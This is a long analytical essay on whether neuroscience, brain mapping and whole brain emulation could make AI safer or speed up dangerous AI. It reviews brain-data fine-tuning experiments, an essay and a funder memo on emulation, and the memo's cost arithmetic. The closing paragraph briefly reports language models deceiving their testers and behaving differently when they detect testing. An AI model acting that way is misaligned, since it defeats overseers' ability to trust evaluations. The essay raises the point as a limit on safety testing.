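Mineault and colleagues count inferring the brain's rewards as one of eight routes from neuroscience to safer AI. The routes differ greatly in how much new data they need.

| Route | What researchers would do | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory models | Train networks to predict how neurons respond to sights and sounds, then find out what makes animal perception so reliable | Recordings from sensory areas, which laboratories can already make in animals |
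| Embodied digital twins | Train a model on brain activity and behaviour, and run it in a virtual body | Much larger recordings than exist, but no connectome |
| Biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its wiring and the properties of its cells | Whole-brain connectomes, plus measurements of cells and synapses |
| Cognitive architectures | Write programs whose separate parts mirror human reasoning | Mainly behavioural experiments |
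| Fine-tuning on brain data | Adjust an existing AI to match human brain activity or judgements | Existing scans for first tests, and many more hours per person after that |
| Evolutionary curriculum | Train AI through stages that resemble animal evolution | Simulated environments |
| Reward and loss functions | Infer what the brain is trying to achieve, including Byrnes's social drives | Existing recordings to begin with, then maps of the inputs to dopamine areas |
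| Interpretability | Use neuroscientists' methods to analyse artificial networks | The AI models themselves |

Only the biophysically detailed models strictly require a map of a whole brain. Several of the other routes can begin with existing data, and interpretability needs no brain data. This supports the general claim that safety needs only part of brain science, though it also counts against the claim that the missing part is a connectome.

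An online summary of *NeuroAI for AI Safety* accepts the criticism that neuroscience has historically moved far too slowly to influence AI. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power behind AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. The programme proposes several large projects for the seven years after 2024, including a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with simplified neurons. According to the programme, the work would still benefit medicine if it came too late for AI. The medical benefit may well justify the spending, but it doesn't justify counting it as spending on AI safety.

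### Training AI on brain data

Fine-tuning is the route researchers have tested most directly, often to see whether it improves robustness. An attacker can alter a photograph of a chihuahua so slightly that no person notices, yet cause a standard image-recognition network to classify it as a microwave with high confidence. People are much harder to fool, so several groups have tried to make networks process images more like a brain does.

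Mineault and colleagues collected four such experiments. In one, a network trained to match the responses of about 8,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex gained 12.9% to 22.5% in accuracy on noisy images. In another, using data from 188 neurons in macaque visual cortex improved accuracy by 9.6% to 20.9% on deliberately altered images. These gains look less impressive because most of the experiments compared the brain-trained network with one that had no defence.

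The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add altered examples to the training data. To compare this with training a network to match brain activity, Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation in which a robust artificial network, the teacher, stood in for the brain. With the smallest data set, an undefended student network classified 45% of the altered examples correctly. Training the student to match the teacher's internal activity raised this to 62%, and adversarial training raised it to 68%. Combining the two methods added at most about 1%, which a developer could also get by roughly doubling the computing power. In a second simulation, the benefit of matching shrank and then vanished as they added noise to the teacher's activity, and real brain recordings are noisy.

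Later experiments with real recordings have not clarified whether networks that resemble the brain are more robust. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), nine adversarially trained networks were no closer to monkey visual cortex than ordinary networks, and if anything slightly further away. Some earlier studies had found the reverse. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) shows that network models can predict brain responses accurately, a usual measure of resemblance to the brain, and still be thrown off by tiny changes to the image.

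The nearest recent test in language models measured language skill rather than safety. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained copies of three small models to predict readers' brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict text. The brain data came from scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading eleven stories from a radio show. Control copies had the same training, but with the scans in shuffled order. On more than 200 language tests, the copies trained to predict brain activity badly did significantly worse overall than the controls, although the results for one of the three models, GPT-2, were weak or inconsistent. Other copies, trained to match the scans more closely, beat the controls in every setting but did worse than the original models in some.

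The tests covered grammar, meaning and reasoning. Better results on them mean greater capability, which Byrnes hopes brain research will not provide.

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing values in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They fine-tuned several language models on people's moral judgements, on brain scans of people reasoning about moral questions, or on both. Fine-tuning did not significantly improve the match between the models and the brains. Mineault and colleagues think there may have been too few scans.

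None of these experiments tests Byrnes's own proposal. Visual cortex and the language areas belong to the learning system, and he never expected them to show where motives come from. A fair test would involve training an AI on a reward taken from a steering circuit, but nobody has yet worked out such a circuit in enough detail to do this.

### Text, wiring and mice

A language model first learns by predicting text, and nothing in that stage resembles a hypothalamus. The closest thing to an animal's steering circuits comes later, when developers reward some answers and penalise others. But those rewards usually stop when training ends, while the animal's circuits keep working for life.

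Byrnes predicted in 2023 that language models would plateau before they could transform the world, and that further progress would come from more brain-like systems, whose developers would need to give them a reward function. His case depends heavily on that forecast. Marblestone and Payne cannot rely on it, because they describe leading AI systems as already rivalling people at many economically important tasks. They point out that these systems also learn from rewards, so better reward design could help current AI. But language models have already learned a great deal about kindness from human writing, and it is unclear what a vole's reward circuit would add.

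Byrnes concedes most of the objection that wiring does not reveal what a circuit is for. He expects a map to need a lot of interpretation and many follow-up experiments, and he would like it to show neuropeptides (slow chemical messengers) and their receptors. Interpretation may be harder for the steering circuits than for the cortex. According to Mineault and colleagues, recent atlases place most of the genetic variety in the brain's cell types below the cortex, so there are more kinds of cell to understand there. Marblestone and Payne plan to label cell types and neurotransmitters in the same tissue as the wiring. The labels would show which chemical messengers a cell can release, but not when it releases them.

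A simple simulation built on the fruit fly's wiring reproduces aspects of feeding and grooming, which is somewhat encouraging. However, biologists had already studied both behaviours closely and knew what to look for. Nobody yet knows what activity to look for in a circuit that tracks loneliness.

Byrnes is also one of the stricter critics of relying on mice. He would much prefer human maps, because he suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. Mineault and colleagues discuss a proposal that splits human values into a part common to mammals, a part that depends on human cognition and a part that comes from culture. Mapping small mammals could inform only the first part. They note, in support of a common core, that dogs became good at reading people because the two species share basic circuits for social behaviour. But people also bred dogs for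 thousands of years to suit themselves, and the resulting animals are friendly but have little sense of ethics.

It may also be unwise to copy the animals' social drives whole. A prairie vole bonds with one mate, and a naked mole-rat cooperates with its own colony. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans wage war and favour their own groups, and they propose copying only selected traits and leaving out others, such as aggression and power-seeking. This works only if the circuits can be separated. If the same cells support bonding with a mate and attacking a rival, an engineer would have trouble copying one without the other. A good map could at least show how far the two circuits overlap.

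## The case that brain emulation research would speed up dangerous AI

Byrnes hopes that researchers can learn where the brain's motives come from without learning much about how it thinks. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is about a project that can't separate the two, because an emulated person has to be as intelligent as a person. Whoever builds one must first have found a way to put human intelligence into a computer. The essay objects to what would happen during the research, but argues that the risks of running a finished emulation would be well worth taking, because AI would otherwise most likely wipe out humanity.

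The argument has four steps.

1. Emulation requires many separate abilities, which researchers will acquire gradually and unevenly.
2. Some of the partial results will be powerful enough for AI developers to use.
3. Finishing is very hard, so a project that makes progress will probably stall partway.
4. The likeliest effect of a project that makes progress is therefore faster AI and no emulation.

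The author thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would do harm, and that the benefit comes only at the very end. Bostrom had earlier worried about AI loosely inspired by the brain, but the essay's idea of a partial emulation is broader. It includes an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron, even though that could not think or learn, and the tools for making one.

Progress will be uneven because some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others. Some regions lie deep, some cell types are rare, and some processes take milliseconds while others take days. The author compares the task to modelling everything a living cell does, which is much harder than copying a program from a hard drive that is difficult to read. The author thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon. A project aimed at emulation is different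 because it has to look for the mechanisms that make people intelligent.

### Whether anyone would take the pieces

One commenter on the essay replied that a sensible project would start with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse would never become a dangerous AI however long it ran. The author worried instead that while the careful project moved on from mice to people, somebody could take the mouse emulation, enlarge its cortex many times over and train the result as an AI.

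The participant also argued that AI companies were improving their systems without learning from brains, so a leak would hardly matter. The author answered that this also undermines the case for emulation. The plan is for an emulated person to improve their own mind and then protect humanity from AI, which assumes the person has some important ability that AI still lacks. Before the project finished, it would have to put that ability into a computer, where AI developers could copy it.

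This argument is a good reply to people who want emulations for their intelligence, but a weaker one to those who mainly want them for their motives. A trustworthy emulation could help guard or judge AI systems even if it were no smarter than they were, and in that case the research behind it might teach AI developers little they didn't already know.

The essay's conclusion depends on probabilities that it does not give. Suppose, with invented figures, that a finished emulation would raise humanity's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, while partial results would lower it by 2 points whether or not the project finished. The project would then be worth starting if more than 10% of projects that produced useful partial results went on to succeed completely. If partial results lowered the chance of survival by 10 points, more than half would have to succeed. The author says these opinions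 are recent, claims no expertise in neuroscience, and has not searched hard for an emulation plan that would withstand the criticism.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Supporters often reply that researchers don't need to measure everything in a brain, because they could train the emulation to behave correctly where data are missing. Researchers have already set some parameters this way in two fruit-fly models cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, training one to match behaviour and the other to perform a task.

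The author thinks this weakens the main reason for trusting an emulation, which is that it copies a human mind. Training finds something that works, and many mechanisms besides the human brain's might work. It is also easier to reward a program for being useful than for being human or kind. The result might behave like the original person for thirty seconds and then diverge, as artificial learning rules changed it in ways no brain would change. Meanwhile, AI developers would have seen how to turn a fragment of a brain into a working AI.

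How serious this is depends on what the builders train the model to match. Zanichelli and colleagues mainly want models that predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, and they would train these on recordings from real neurons. They cite Holler and colleagues, who found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. Such training keeps the model close to biology. But Holler's result concerns one electrical property, and nobody can watch individual synapses change over several days in an intact brain at the resolution a model would need. Builders would therefore be most tempted to train for general usefulness when modelling learning, where a departure from the human original could do great harm over time.

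Researchers could build an emulation that cannot learn. It would reveal little about how brains acquire new ideas, so it should be safer to develop. The author thinks it would also be of little use, because a language model can already do roughly what a person who lasts one minute can. Another participant wanted to combine many such copies into a larger reasoning system. The author asked whether copies lasting thirty seconds each could really save the world within five years this way, and what they would add to a modern AI that can run for longer.

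Another shortcut is to model one neuron, or one small column of cortex, extremely well and repeat it across the brain. According to the essay, this would make matters worse, because AI developers would want a component that works wherever they put it.

### Why secrecy probably wouldn't work

A single well-funded project could in principle keep its work secret until it had a complete emulation. The author finds this implausible because a human emulation would be far more complex than anything people have built. Building one would take many years and a large staff, and staff who changed jobs could spread what they knew. Outsiders might also benefit just from learning that something could be done.

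The project might try to avoid discovering anything reusable by scanning a whole brain, running the copy, and destroying its work if the copy failed. The author accepts that this is logically possible but expects it to fail in practice, though without arguing the point at length. Engineers need to test small pieces before they build a whole brain, and most proposals for making emulation easier involve understanding something instead of merely copying it. Even a pure copying method would work on a patch of cortex before it worked on a whole brain.

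A leak does the most harm if a long time passes between the first useful partial result and the finished emulation. If the last stages took six months, an AI company might not have time to exploit what it had learned. The author expects the gap to be much longer, and the range of problems still unsolved in worms and mice makes that likely.

The same difficulty affects proposals to halt AI while emulation catches up. Governments can count chips, but theoretical work and small experiments are much harder to police. The author therefore regards emulation research during a pause as a form of AI research that would gradually weaken the pause. An agreement that allowed emulation would at least need rules about who could see the results.

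### Exceptions, and the companies already looking

The author grants several exceptions. Partial emulations may be harder to exploit than the essay supposes, or an emulation that copies only the brain's electrical activity may be both easy to build and useful. Connectomics may do more good than harm if researchers avoid working out how the brain learns. The author would also accept some risk for brain–computer interfaces if they offered a good way to raise human intelligence, but doesn't see how they would.

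One exception would arise if somebody else had already discovered the brain's dangerous learning methods but had not yet turned them into a powerful AI. An emulation project would then have few secrets to leak, and racing to finish it could make sense. The author names Flourish and Astera Neuro as two groups that might create this situation.

Flourish is a startup led by Thomas Reardon, who created the project that became Internet Explorer and later sold a neural interface company to Meta. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that he was raising money to develop AI that uses less energy, and that Lux Capital and Google Ventures had agreed to be major investors, though the terms could still change. According to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, Flourish was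 seeking about $500 million and planned to use connectomics and neuroscience to design new AI architectures. The essay quotes a Flourish neuroscientist who wants data at several scales to help find the brain's "core algorithm".

Astera Neuro, led by the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, is part of the Astera Institute. The institute has promised it more than $600 million over the next decade to study consciousness, cognition and intelligent behaviour (Astera Institute, *Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program*, 2025). The institute says that its neuroscientists will work closely with its AI team, and that principles found in the brain can guide the building of AI "world models", which represent how the world works and changes.

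These groups show that wealthy people are ready to apply brain research to AI, but they have not shown that it will work. Any one emulation project also matters less, because Flourish or Astera may find the same things anyway. The author replies that a determined new project could still add to the damage.

### Byrnes's defence of connectomics

Byrnes mostly agrees about emulation. If somebody announced a project to emulate the brain and gave no details, he would guess that it was harmful, though he would want to ask questions first. He disagrees about mapping. He argues that because the cortex is so uniform, scientists can study its learning method in a tiny piece, without a whole-brain map. Thousands of small studies have already done so, and existing atlases show which genes are active in every type of cell in the mouse cortex. He thinks that if those data are dangerous, it is too late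 to withhold them.

The steering circuits are not uniform. Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully describe only about ten of the circuits' few thousand cell groups each year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take three centuries. He wants a connectome to help choose which groups to study first.

The essay agrees that a map alone would not produce an emulation but leaves open whether it would help AI. Human cortex might differ enough from mouse cortex to suggest new ideas, and publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build. A published map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex already exists, which weakens the first worry, though it covers only one region. A possible compromise is to map only the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes would lose the connections from the learned parts of the brain but get most of what he wants, and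 the map would add little to what is known about cortex.

They then discussed whether anyone should trust an argument like his. Many AI safety researchers have said that their work would speed up AI only slightly while doing a great deal for safety, and both men think the results have often been bad. The author concludes that funders can't tell the good projects from the bad, so they should fund other kinds of work, even though some of these projects may be good. Byrnes calls this an overreaction and wants people to examine each argument. Yet he also complains that researchers developing new kinds of AI sincerely describe dangerous work as safe, and that they will persuade their colleagues and regulators too. His complaint is fairly good evidence for the author's view of funders.

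Byrnes offers a test that funders could apply, which is whether AI developers need a discovery to build advanced AI. If they do, somebody will make it before advanced AI arrives, so safety researchers gain little by publishing it early. Developers mostly do not need to know how to design a humane reward, so they neglect the question, and research on it could help safety without speeding up AI much. The author agrees that such work is probably safe because it avoids the central questions about how intelligence works, but expects it to fail for the same reason. In the author's view, a reward is of little use unless the AI keeps the intended values as it learns and changes itself, and understanding that would require understanding intelligence. Byrnes thinks this asks too much, since nobody demands such a guarantee about the values of future generations, but the author replies that future generations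 will be human.

The underlying disagreement is about how much earlier to let AI arrive in return for progress on alignment. The author thinks that a treaty, professional norms and social stigma could delay AI considerably, and that AI is more likely than not over twenty years away. The author would not shorten a thirty-year pause by two years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years, but warned that these figures might misrepresent the choice. Byrnes puts the chance of AI taking more than twenty years at somewhat below half and thinks a worldwide halt to basic AI research is extremely unlikely. He would accept a small risk of speeding AI up because he sees no other plan with better odds. He also thinks brain mapping would be useful in a world where AI develops more slowly, in which a basic human connectome might arrive around 2040 or 2050.

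### How much brain research speeds up AI

Neuroscience has contributed less to recent AI than the name "neural network" suggests. The original idea came from a simple model of neurons that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in the 1940s. AI developers built on their framework, although Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that it was "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired.

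*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* lists twenty major innovations in AI and rates how much neuroscience influenced each one. It rates the influence as strong for two, the neural network itself and the convolutional networks used for images. It rates the influence as weak for five others and finds none for the remaining thirteen, including the transformer design behind today's language models. Some ideas that seem to have come from neuroscience appeared in AI first. The learning rule based on errors in expected reward dates from 1988, and neuroscientists matched it to dopamine only in 1997.

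From this history and from spending, the memo's author guesses that neuroscience supplies about 3% of AI progress on average, and thinks zero the single likeliest figure. Call this share *F*, let *N* be annual spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, and suppose advanced AI is *T* years away. Neuroscience then accounts for *F* × *T* years of the progress, and a new investment *I* pays for *I* / (*N* × *T*) of the neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives the time by which the investment brings AI forward:

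acceleration in years = F × I / N

*T* cancels, so the result is the same whether AI is five or thirty years away. The memo applies the formula to $100 million of emulation research, with *N* at $1–2 billion a year.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Investment as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AI arrives earlier by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

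Elsewhere in the same calculation, the memo puts spending on relevant neuroscience at $2–4 billion a year, which would roughly halve the central figure. That matters much less than the assumption that a dollar spent on emulation speeds up AI exactly as much as an average dollar spent on the rest of the field. The essay rejects this assumption because emulation researchers would deliberately look for what makes people intelligent. It accepts that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far, but argues that this is because neuroscience hasn't yet got far enough. If so, the list of twenty innovations is a poor guide to what will happen once neuroscience has advanced further.

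One version of the memo's estimate allows for a sudden breakthrough. It supposes a 20% chance per decade that current methods stall and neuroscience supplies the missing idea, bringing AI forward by five years. That amounts to a 10% share of progress. Using the central spending figure, an extra $100 million would then bring AI forward by about two and a half days. This is an average, and the actual risk is a very small chance of losing years.

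The essay and the memo also estimate different things. The essay considers a project that makes serious progress, while the memo averages over everything $100 million might fund, most of which would fail. Both estimates could be right, since a small emulation project will probably achieve almost nothing and so may do almost no harm.

For connectomics, the estimate makes the dispute over how much delay is worth look less important. By the memo's formula, the $150 million that Marblestone and Payne want would bring AI forward by a little over a day. If each year of earlier arrival lowered humanity's chance of survival by a full percentage point, a day would lower it by about 0.003 points, and a very small gain in alignment from mapping could make up for that. The essay's author, however, was imagining a loss of two years, several hundred times as much. Byrnes and the author should therefore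 argue first about how large the acceleration would be. Even if the memo is wrong by a factor of ten, the added risk from a modest mapping programme seems small by this measure, though Byrnes still has to show that the mapping would help.

The formula is less reassuring for anyone who wants emulation to arrive before AI. At the same rate, spending $10 billion would bring AI forward by about eleven weeks. But that sum is several times the memo's estimate of annual world spending on the relevant neuroscience, and a project of that size might reach the partial results the essay warns about, in which case past averages would be a poor guide to the damage.

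## The case that brain emulation will come too late and cost too much to help

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo from April 2026, puts the harm from $100 million of emulation research at about a day of faster AI and the benefit close to zero. It appeared under the username djbinder on Defenses in Depth. According to *Introducing Defenses in Depth*, members of the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, share their internal research on this blog. The username suggests that the author is Damon Binder. *Damon Binder*, a profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, describes him as a former physicist who works on that team. The author wrote the main text with help from the AI model Claude, which also wrote most of the appendices. The appendices contain the detailed arithmetic, some of which doesn't hold up.

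The memo argues first that emulation will arrive after advanced AI, which the author expects within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Even a superintelligent AI would probably need more than a year to develop emulation, because somebody would still have to grow neurons, slice tissue and scan it. The memo's second claim is that emulations would add little even if they came sooner. If that is right, a breakthrough in scanning would not be enough to make the case for emulation.

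In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons has partly moved towards the same view, although he is much keener on the technology. He began his research mainly to make AI safer, hoping that thought and behaviour taken directly from human brains would bring an AI closer to human values. The speed of AI development has made him less sure of this, and he now thinks the benefits to science and medicine may be greater.

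### How many chips one person would need

Most of the work of simulating a brain is in the synapses. The memo starts from a model in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues that divides each neuron into five compartments and updates the whole brain every tenth of a millisecond. Each synapse takes about 80,000 arithmetic operations a second, so a human brain takes

170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

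The neurons add only about 2%. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the memo uses as its unit, performs about 67 trillion operations of this kind a second, so the arithmetic would need about 200,000 H100s. Reading the data for every synapse 10,000 times a second would need about 900,000, even if efficient storage cut the traffic by 90%.

Nearly all of this computation is unnecessary. A cortical neuron fires one to five times a second, so no spike arrives at a given synapse in more than 99.9% of the updates. An event-driven program updates each synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how the synapse has changed since the last spike. The author estimates that this would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster, and storing numbers less precisely would double the speed again. About 5,000 chips could then do the arithmetic, even with plasticity included. Memory becomes the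 limit, because the chips have to store the state of every synapse, even inactive ones.

The main text puts that state at 3 to 5 petabytes. At 80 gigabytes a chip, storing it would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips, yet the memo gives 10,000 to 40,000 and bases its costs on 20,000. According to the last appendix, the lower figures assume that the program deletes the brain's weakest synapses, and the author has also rounded them down.

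| Assumption | Memory (petabytes) | Chips needed at 80 GB each | Chips in the memo | Hourly cost of the chips needed, at $2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synapses deleted, learning variables kept at full precision | 4.5 | 56,000 | – | $112,000 |
| No synapses deleted | 3.5 | 44,000 | 40,000 | $88,000 |
| Moderate deletion | 2 | 25,000 | 20,000 | $50,000 |
| Aggressive deletion | 1 | 12,500 | 10,000 | $25,000 |

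The main text then says deletion could lower the count further, which counts the same saving twice. According to the appendix, nobody has validated deletion in a detailed brain simulation. Deletion also fits poorly with the goal of copying a particular brain closely, since the central estimate removes about two-fifths of that brain's synapses. A cautious builder would plan for at least 44,000 chips of this size.

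Schons also arrives at 20,000 chips, but for the simplest kind of neuron model, and the memo relies on the survey he led, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. His essay gives a reason to think that the number is too low. He says that a 2024 simulation at Fudan University, which gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, had five to ten times too few. That implies 3,000 to 6,000 synapses per neuron, while the memo's total of 170 trillion synapses implies about 2,000. The higher counts would require 1.5 to 3 times as much memory. But newer chips hold more memory than an H100, so a builder would need fewer of them.

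The Fudan simulation is the closest there is to a real test. It simulated about five minutes of activity in 86 billion simplified neurons, using 14,000 chips and running at 1/120th of natural speed. Its wiring was a guess based on an MRI scan of one of its researchers. According to Schons, communication between chips slowed it down more than arithmetic did.

### The price of an hour's thought

The memo assumes that a chip rents for $2 an hour, so 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. What matters to an employer is the cost of an hour of the emulated person's own time:

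cost per hour of thought = chips × hourly rent ÷ speed relative to a human

The author thinks an emulation could run at up to five times human speed, so an hour of thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000. A skilled office worker costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would be 40 to 200 times as expensive.

Five times human speed is probably too optimistic, judging by other figures in the appendix. 20,000 H100s can read at most about 60 petabytes a second. Spikes reach synapses scattered across the memory, and by the appendix's estimate, scattered reading achieves only 10% to 30% of the maximum, or 6 to 18 petabytes a second. Even after the deletions, and with neurons firing only once a second, emulating a brain at normal speed requires reading about 6 petabytes a second. The emulation would therefore run at one to three times human speed, or more slowly if its neurons fired more often. An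 hour of thought would cost at least $13,000.

At three times human speed, Salamon's country with a four-year lead would gain twelve years of thinking time, rather than the four thousand it would gain at a thousand times human speed. Reaching the higher speed would take quite different hardware, not just more chips. The program would have to finish each update in a tenth of a microsecond, and a message between chips takes about a microsecond.

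Emulation looks even more expensive when compared with AI. The 20,000 chips needed to emulate one person could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current AI model. The memo also estimates that writing a 2,000-word document would cost a few cents with an AI and more than $100,000 with an emulation, which would take several hours. The AI figure counts only the finished document, and many models now generate far more text than that while reasoning. But even if the AI generated a hundred times as much text, it would still be about ten thousand times cheaper.

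Computing power also limits how many emulated people could be run. The memo uses an estimate from the forecast *AI 2027* that the world will have computing power equal to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One per cent of that would run fifty emulations, or roughly half as many without the deletions.

The author considers making emulations cheaper by distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the full simulation. The savings may be large. The memo cites Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would match the brain's useful work, several hundred times fewer than even the event-driven simulation requires. Imitating a few seconds of behaviour could be fairly easy. But the trainers might have to run the full emulation through a whole year, at a cost of $350 million at human speed, to capture how a person's beliefs change over that year.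 The smaller network would also be an imitation of the brain rather than a copy.

The $2 rent is a market price, and it would fall sharply if governments banned the training and use of advanced AI, since the main customers for the chips would disappear. If 20,000 existing chips stood idle, the electricity to run them would cost $3,000 an hour, assuming that each draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling and that electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. At one to three times human speed, an hour of thought would cost $1,000 to $3,000, or 5 to 15 times as much as the skilled worker. The memo's cost argument is therefore much weaker under a ban, which is when people would most want emulations. This discount would vanish if governments enforced the ban by impounding the chips. Even if they didn't, inspectors would need some way to tell a data centre running an emulation from one running an AI.

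### Copying trusted people

To be useful, an emulation must have something that an AI built from scratch lacks. The author considers four possibilities and quickly dismisses two. The first is emulations' familiar, limited abilities, which the author dismisses because engineers could more easily design such limits into an AI. The second is that the public might trust emulations more, which the author dismisses because living people with AI tools could sit on oversight bodies instead. The other two are that an emulation is a particular person, with that person's expertise, and that it has human values from the start. In the memo's cost-effectiveness model, the author gives a 10% chance that copies of trusted people would provide a safety benefit that nothing cheaper could.

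Supporters most often propose copying people whom everyone trusts and putting the copies to work while AI is dangerous. The organiser of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion of David Dalrymple's proposal, called the idea "huge if true". The memo's author objects to its cost, speed and lateness, and adds that scanning kills the volunteer, at least temporarily, and that nobody could rely on the copy's work without great confidence in its accuracy.

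The worry about accuracy comes from the effects of drugs. Benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and the antidepressants called SSRIs alter how people process emotion, yet neither has to rewire the brain to do so. But people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The author concludes that an emulation can tolerate a fair amount of error in the rules by which neurons fire, but not in the rules by which they learn. A copy with slightly wrong learning rules might be "effectively drunk or insane", or it might stay coherent but gradually become a different person, as somebody might after years on a drug.

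The drug evidence doesn't separate the two kinds of rule as neatly as this suggests. A benzodiazepine strengthens inhibition between neurons and makes people drowsy long before any slow change in their wiring. So small errors in the firing rules might also matter if they affected the whole brain at once. This makes the author's general point stronger, since even a copy that worked for only an hour would have to be very accurate.

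Operators could limit gradual drift by running each copy for a day, then starting a fresh one from the original scan with written notes from its predecessor. This would also save the cost of running a copy while it sleeps. The arrangement might suit emulations that check an AI's work or approve its requests, but it would work poorly for research, because researchers need much longer than a day to master a new problem and notes pass on only part of what they learn.

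The best reply on cost is that it matters little if governments have restricted AI and want a trusted human mind. This answers the comparison with AI, but living people are trusted human minds too, and they would still be several times cheaper even if the emulations ran on otherwise idle chips. For most guarding and checking, a government could hire more people. The reply works better for very rare talent, because no salary can buy fifty copies of the best researcher in a field. Running fifty copies round the clock would cost about $17.5 billion a year at cloud prices, or about $1.3 billion on idle chips. A government that had given up advanced AI might think this worth paying.

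Copying a trusted person would have to wait until researchers can emulate a particular individual well, though. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains to fill the gaps in each. A generic emulation would lack the record of good conduct and the special expertise that make copying a trusted person attractive.

### Starting with a person and making them smarter

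A more ambitious plan is to continue the gradual self-improvement described earlier until the emulated person is superintelligent. The memo's author objects that everyone else would have to stop improving AI in the meantime, even though AI would already be more capable and easier to improve. The author also doubts that a brain is a good starting point. If a small chemical change can alter someone's personality, making them far more intelligent is likely to alter it more, and engineers would probably find the effects harder to interpret than changes to a system they had designed.

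Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that this could work. Engineers could save the person before each change, make the change to a copy, and ask the original whether the copy still seemed to care about the same things. If it didn't, they could go back to the saved version. This is an advantage over the equivalent plan with AI, because an AI developer can save earlier versions too but may have none whose values are worth going back to.

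Cost is a bigger obstacle here than in the first use, because each change needs a long trial. A shift in values might take a month or more to show, and running an emulation for a month at human speed costs about $29 million at cloud prices. A hundred such trials would cost $2.9 billion, and most changes would probably fail. The original might also be unable to judge a copy that had become much cleverer, especially if the copy wanted to pass. People already face a similar problem when they judge an advanced AI. Making changes in small steps would make the copy easier to judge but lengthen the project, so the plan needs an AI ban that lasts well beyond the first successful emulation.

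### A reference copy of human values

In the least demanding proposal, researchers would study an emulation as a working example of human values and use what they learned to align an AI. This would take only a few emulations, so the cost of running them matters less.

The author thinks such a specimen is unnecessary. Language models have learned a rich account of human morality from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without killing them. One person's values may not represent everybody's, so a fair sample would require more deaths. Byrnes wants to learn how brains generate rewards, but neuroscience should provide those lessons long before anyone completes an emulation. Researchers might also want to see what people would believe after years of reflection, but the author considers such reflection the hardest behaviour to emulate, speed up or check.

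The best reply is that describing values differs from having them. A language model may accurately predict which action people would call kind and still have no tendency to choose it. An emulation would contain whatever makes a person choose it, and researchers could run experiments on the emulation that are impossible with a living subject. They could ask it the same moral question a thousand times, changing one detail each time, without it remembering the earlier versions. They could also alter a circuit and see which judgements changed.

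A brain emulation would be excellent research material, but it is not clear what an AI developer would do with it. The last steps of Byrnes's plan, from a finding about the brain to a trained AI, are just as unproven for emulation. The author allows that emulations might help define human values in the longer run, which seems about right.

### Whether an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI

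The memo's author also doubts that a human mind would be safer than an artificial one, which supporters could still argue even if they accepted much of this. By the time emulations exist, developers will have put far more work into designing, aligning and testing language models, and they can see much more of what happens inside a model than inside a person. People are not reliably trustworthy either, and even a perfect copy of a good person might behave badly after waking up without a body among thousands of duplicates.

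The point about visibility should compare language models with emulations, not with living brains. An emulation is a program, so its operators could read the state of every neuron and synapse, pause it, replay a decision and change one cell to see what happened. They would understand less of what they saw, because researchers have years of practice at analysing language models and none at analysing emulations. A human brain emulation would also be much larger, with about a thousand times as many parameters as the leading AI models of late 2025, by Schons's estimate. Language models are therefore easier to study, but access to a model's internals doesn't by itself reveal its intentions. An inspector would also need a method that reliably detects a concealed goal.

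AI has a clearer advantage in testing. A developer can try a language model in many thousands of situations for very little money, whereas $10 million buys 250 hours of an emulation running at human speed. Supporters can reply that friends, colleagues and ordinary temptation have already tested the original person for decades. If the copy is faithful, that is better evidence of character than any laboratory test. To check that it is faithful, researchers could interview the volunteer at length before the scan and put the same questions to the copy. This would reveal an obvious error on the first day but not a slow drift over months, because the original would no longer be alive for comparison.

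More testing doesn't establish that AI is trustworthy, either. Developers' own tests have caught language models deceiving their testers. Finding such behaviour is useful, but it counts against the model, and a clean result is weak evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. An emulated person could also deceive testers, so emulation has no advantage here until someone shows that the copy is accurate.

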